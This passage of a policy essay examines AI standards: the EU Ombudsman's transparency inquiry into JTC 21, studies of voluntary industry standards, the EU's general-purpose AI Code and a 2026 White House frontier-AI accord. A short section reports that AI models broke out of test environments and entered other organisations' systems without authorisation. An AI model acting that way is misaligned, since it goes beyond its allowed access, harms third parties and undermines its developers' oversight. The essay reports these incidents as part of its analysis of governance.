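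The 2023 case also produced some evidence on the financial argument, since the standards organisations could show little damage to their sales after years of free posting. This is encouraging but not conclusive for Europe, because American laws often incorporate old editions, and a company that wants the current one still has to buy it. The Commission, by contrast, tends to cite the current editions that customers need.

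These rulings would be hard to apply to American AI laws. Colorado's 2024 Act named ISO/IEC 42001 as one way to earn legal protection, but did not require any company to follow the standard. A publisher has a weaker case for posting a standard when the law only rewards its use.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Free access to finished standards did not satisfy Corporate Europe Observatory, which also wanted to know who was writing them. It asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission answered that it did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. By then the group had already complained to the Ombudsman, on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to do four things:

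- publish the experts' affiliations
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the balance of interests on the committee.

Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions. She also asked to inspect a list of the experts' names and affiliations. The Commission had said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, a position she found hard to reconcile with the case law.

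In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but rejected most of the complainant's requests. It argued that minutes and drafts are not part of EU law, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to them, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Their rules keep working documents within the standardisation system. Under their code of conduct, participants also should not reveal who said what outside the official minutes without consent.

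Five officials in the Commission's AI Office can open JTC 21's folders on the online platform, and CEN (2026) reports that the Commission has permanent access to its draft standards. This complicates the claim that the Commission doesn't hold the documents. Being able to read a file on someone else's system may not count as holding it, but few people outside the Commission will find that distinction convincing.

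The complainant had suggested adopting the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a sound reason not to copy all the rules, but the more modest request to publish the experts' employers would not exclude anyone. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing minutes for free might conceivably reduce their sales, but it is hard to see how a list of employers would.

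Anjinho was not fully satisfied, and in April 2026 she called for a meeting between her staff and Commission officials to find out whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards, not on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The 2024 judgment therefore left room for readings other than the Commission's.

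The European Ombudsman closed case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed their work meaningfully, and was trying to involve more of civil society.

She nevertheless made a series of suggestions for the Commission to use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to open up their procedures. The word "encourage" suggests that she did not think the Commission could simply order them to. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission. It could use the six-monthly reports from CEN and CENELEC, which must already cover how well different interests are represented, by asking for a breakdown of experts by employer and publishing it.

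The Commission had by then gone some way towards the complainant's position. Its October proposal would require the standards organisations to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from the Greek open technologies organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. The list will not resolve the main disagreement between the two counts if it names consultancies but not their clients.

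The proposal would also strengthen the duty of European and national bodies to include small firms, civil society, universities and public authorities. The small-business group SBS and two allied organisations welcomed the proposal's aims in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, but called for stronger representation of small companies. ANEC has warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. JTC 21 already had to make that trade-off when a small drafting group took over its six most delayed standards. Most of the first AI standards will probably be finished before the new rules could require anyone to publish who wrote them.

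## Do these standards reduce harm, and do they fit the most capable models?

Older voluntary standards have a mixed record, and those with outside audits tend to get better results. The main studies concern pollution and workplaces, so they are only indirect evidence of what AI standards will do. The general AI standards also leave out the tests and limits that matter most for the most capable models. The EU and the White House have each backed a separate document meant to fill that gap.

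### A chemical standard without auditors

The American chemical industry tried a voluntary standard as its reputation declined. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

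The programme had a lot in common with today's AI management standards. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but they chose their own targets, and a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each year they assessed themselves and sent the results to the association. No outsider had to check the results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a public register in which American factories must report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and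 industry.

Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. On a second measure, which compares firms within the same sector, members fell behind by 0.045 points a year, a small gap equal to about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly results.

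The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so that the result depended on firms that joined or left during the period, the gap on the second measure was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. Emissions are also only part of what the programme covered, and members might have done better in other areas, such as preparing for emergencies.

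King and Lenox suspect that some firms joined for protection. Membership made good and bad firms look alike, and after an accident a firm could cite its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice. An AI company could cite a standard in the same way in a negligence case.

### Two ISO standards with auditors

ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, has a better record. It is also a management system standard and sets no limit on pollution, but a company needs an outside audit to be certified. Potoski and Prakash (2005) call it a programme with a "weak sword" because its monitoring and sanctions are limited. In *Covenants with weak swords*, they analysed more than 3,000 facilities regulated as major pollution sources under the US Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

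In a companion paper on nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) estimated that certified facilities also complied with the law better than they would have without joining. Other researchers are less optimistic. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* cites studies on both sides and notes that the vast majority of facilities with an environmental management system never have a third party certify it.

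The evidence on ISO 9001 covers outcomes for companies and their workers. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Surviving adopters also had faster growth in sales, jobs and average pay, according to Levine and Toffel's 2008 working paper. Injury rates fell slightly at adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

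That last result is modest for anyone hoping that a management standard will prevent harm. ISO 9001 is meant to improve quality, not workplace safety, so the result doesn't mean the standard failed at its purpose. But it does show that a standard can benefit the company that adopts it without doing much for the people who might get hurt.

### Better firms may be the ones that join

All these studies must account for selection bias, which arises when the companies that adopt a standard already differ from those that don't. Suppose careful companies have 10 accidents a year each and careless ones have 30. If all the careful companies get certified and none of the careless ones do, certified companies will average 20 fewer accidents a year than the rest, even if certification has no effect.

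Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing similar companies. Levine and Toffel used data such as past injury costs to estimate how likely each company was to adopt ISO 9001, then matched adopters with non-adopters that had been about equally likely to adopt. Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data. A new manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and replace dangerous machinery, and a researcher who doesn't know about the manager would credit the certificate with any resulting fall in injuries. The result on survival is especially open to doubt, because a company that expects to close next year is unlikely to pay for an audit.

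In the chemical industry, by contrast, the dirtier firms joined. Either pattern could occur in AI, because a company with good records can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cheaply, while a company with a poor reputation has the most to gain from one.

The contrast between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 suggests that outside audit helps, but the two programmes also differ in other ways. Firms joined Responsible Care automatically through their trade association, whereas facilities chose to adopt ISO 14001. A better reason to believe in audits is that they address a weakness King and Lenox identified, that outsiders couldn't tell which members were making an effort. They concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders".

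Their positive example is the American nuclear industry, whose safety programme was backed by a government regulator that could punish a plant. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. By 2002, Responsible Care also had a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

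An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor comes from outside the company and is better informed than a customer. But the auditor checks the company's system against limits the company set for itself, so the audit is better at detecting when a company neglects its limits than when it sets lax ones.

### What the evidence on AI leaves unmeasured

Much of the public evidence on AI standards comes from companies that hold certificates or sell them. IBM reported an audit with no failures, and an executive at Synthesia credited standards with giving the company structure. These accounts may well be accurate, but they don't measure any of the following:

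- whether certified companies' products cause less harm than those of similar companies without a certificate
- how often using the NIST AI RMF leads a company to delay or cancel a release
- whether accredited auditors find more problems than unaccredited ones
- whether any benefit is worth what small companies pay for it.

Recent incidents don't settle whether these standards reduce harm either. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a certificate doesn't rule out a serious incident.

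It is much harder to tell whether the standard made incidents less likely, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The public registry entry for Anthropic's certificate gives no scope, so readers can't tell from it whether the auditor looked at test environments. A company that searches hard for incidents and publishes them will also look worse than one that does neither, much as a careful chemical firm might have appeared to pollute more than a careless one.

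A proper study would follow certified and uncertified firms over time. Suppose hiring-software firms that get certified raise their average shortlisting ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 over two years, while similar uncertified firms go from 0.70 to 0.78. The certified firms gained 0.10, but they would probably have gained 0.08 without the certificate, so the best estimate of its effect is 0.02.

A researcher would need the ratios to run this study, but firms generally don't have to publish them. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required factories, including those outside the programme, to report emissions. They warned that in many industries such an investigation "would be almost impossible". AI looks like one of those industries for now, and issuing more certificates won't change that unless companies also have to disclose results.

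### What general standards leave out

A general standard that worked well for hiring software could still miss the worst dangers of a frontier model. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF are meant for any organisation with any kind of AI. A frontier developer could include the following safeguards under either one, but neither spells them out.

A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which a developer must add protections or withhold the model. For example, a developer might decide to restrict access to any model that can guide a beginner through a cyberattack on a hospital. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the developer to set risk criteria, but the criteria need not mention what the model can do.

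**Tests for dangerous abilities.** Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon is harder than testing for hiring bias, which a firm can do with old applications and a spreadsheet. The weapons test requires specialists, secure facilities and a way to tell whether the model is performing at its best. NIST's profile for generative AI lists this risk but sets no passing score for such a test.

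Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to remove its safeguards. None of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 is devoted to protecting weights, although a company could add its own.

Experience won't fill these gaps either. A hiring firm can count wrongful rejections and improve, but a developer can't use trial and error to learn how much risk of an engineered pandemic is acceptable.

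### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a standard for frontier models. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk" (William Fry, *EU publishes final draft of general purpose AI code of practice*). Systemic risks include help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over the model (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

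The safety chapter deals with all three gaps above. A developer that signs it commits to defining levels of risk in terms of what its models can do, testing the models against those levels, and protecting the weights from theft. The developer still decides how much risk to accept, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001, but it can't leave these subjects out.

The chapter also covers management. Under Commitment 8, a signatory must decide who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the management of those risks, who provides assurance that it is working, and who oversees it all. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment and offers a detailed checklist. The report was published in October, more than a year after the Code appeared. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, one of the Code's less technical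 parts, because the need for clarification is greatest there.

Signing the Code is optional, but providers of general-purpose models have had obligations under the AI Act since 2 August 2025 whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. William Fry says the Commission treats signing as strong proof of compliance. Developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

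This falls short of a presumption of conformity. If the Commission doubts, for example, that a developer who signed the Code properly tested a new model for cyberattack skills, it can ask for the tests that the Code calls for. If the tests look sound, the developer is in a strong position, but the Commission isn't legally obliged to presume that the developer has complied with the Act.

The Code is meant to serve this purpose until a harmonised standard replaces it. That could take a long time, since JTC 21 is already late with its drafts for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can withdraw at any time and has to sign again if the Code changes. It would still be bound by the Act after withdrawing, so the Code has more force behind it than Responsible Care had.

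### The White House commitment

The American document is much shorter and has no statutory basis. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

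Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
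3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer may be the most useful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's staff had noticed the danger and its executives failed to act. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team could catch this kind of failure, provided its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

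The third layer goes further than Responsible Care did at first, but the four layers contain no threshold or required test for an auditor to check against. One company could hire an evaluator to attack its models for three months, another could hire a firm to confirm that its controls exist on paper, and both could claim to have kept the commitment.

Companies face no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency has the clearest power to act if a company falsely advertises that it is honouring the accord.

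Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the document a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Even two of the signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, called it only a start.

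Research on self-regulation gives some reason for hope as well as doubt. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three common problems: bad performers join to improve their image, members stop trying once they are in, and other companies benefit from a better reputation without doing the work. The accord has six large signatories, so it should be fairly easy to see who is slacking, and each has a lot to lose from a disaster at any of the others. The nuclear programme also had few members, but it had a regulator behind it, while the accord only refers vaguely to laws that might follow.

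A signatory that copies the four layers into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53 would make a moral promise legally binding.

### Are standards too slow?

Critics of formal standards can argue that AI models improve too quickly for standards to keep up. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that pace held for the three years a standard can take to write, the task length would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold.

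The table applies this rate, and METR's older estimate of seven months, to some of the periods that matter for standards.

| Period | Months | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year between surveillance audits | 12 | 3 times | 10 times |
| Longest gap between reviews of the EU Code | 24 | 11 times | 100 times |
| A three-year drafting period | 36 | 35 times | 1,000 times |
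| ISO/IEC 42001, from project start to publication | 40 | 50 times | 2,200 times |

The larger figures should not be read as forecasts. Models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and a thousand times that is about 14 years of full-time work, a length at which the measure may not mean much. The estimates are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and it warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. But the objection still holds at the slower rate, because a committee that started work on a test for dangerous abilities three years ago would have designed it for very different models.

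The usual reply is that process standards age more slowly than technical ones. A list of questions that a safe model should be unable to answer may be useless within a year, but a rule that a named executive must approve each release makes as much sense for a model that works for 27 hours as for one that works for five minutes. ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old this month, and its clauses on responsibilities, records and internal audits don't look dated.

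That reply is right about those clauses, but other clauses require processes that depend on assumptions about the technology. Having a person review the output is a sensible safeguard when the output is a paragraph, but it is almost meaningless when an agent has done several days' work overnight. Requiring tests before release relies on the assumption that the danger starts at release, yet several of the incidents in 2026 happened during testing. An annual audit relies on what the auditor saw still being roughly true a few months later.

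Process standards also last partly because they are vague. A clause that requires a company to "define and document" its tests won't go out of date, because it doesn't name any tests. That may be tolerable for hiring software, where discrimination law and the four-fifths rule supply some of the missing detail. Much less outside detail exists for frontier models, so a process standard leaves the hardest decisions to the developer.

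Dividing the work would make more sense. A formal standard could fix the parts that change slowly, such as who may stop a release and what the company must record. Tests and thresholds could go in a separate document that its authors can revise every few months. Independent experts drafted the EU Code in about ten months, which shows that such a document can be written faster than a formal standard, but reviewing it every two years is still slow for a list of tests.

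Writing a standard faster gives outsiders less chance to object. Countries spend years on an ISO standard partly because they have to answer each other's objections. The White House signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. They know more about frontier models than any national committee does and could probably write a test in weeks, but they would be writing tests that their own models have to pass.
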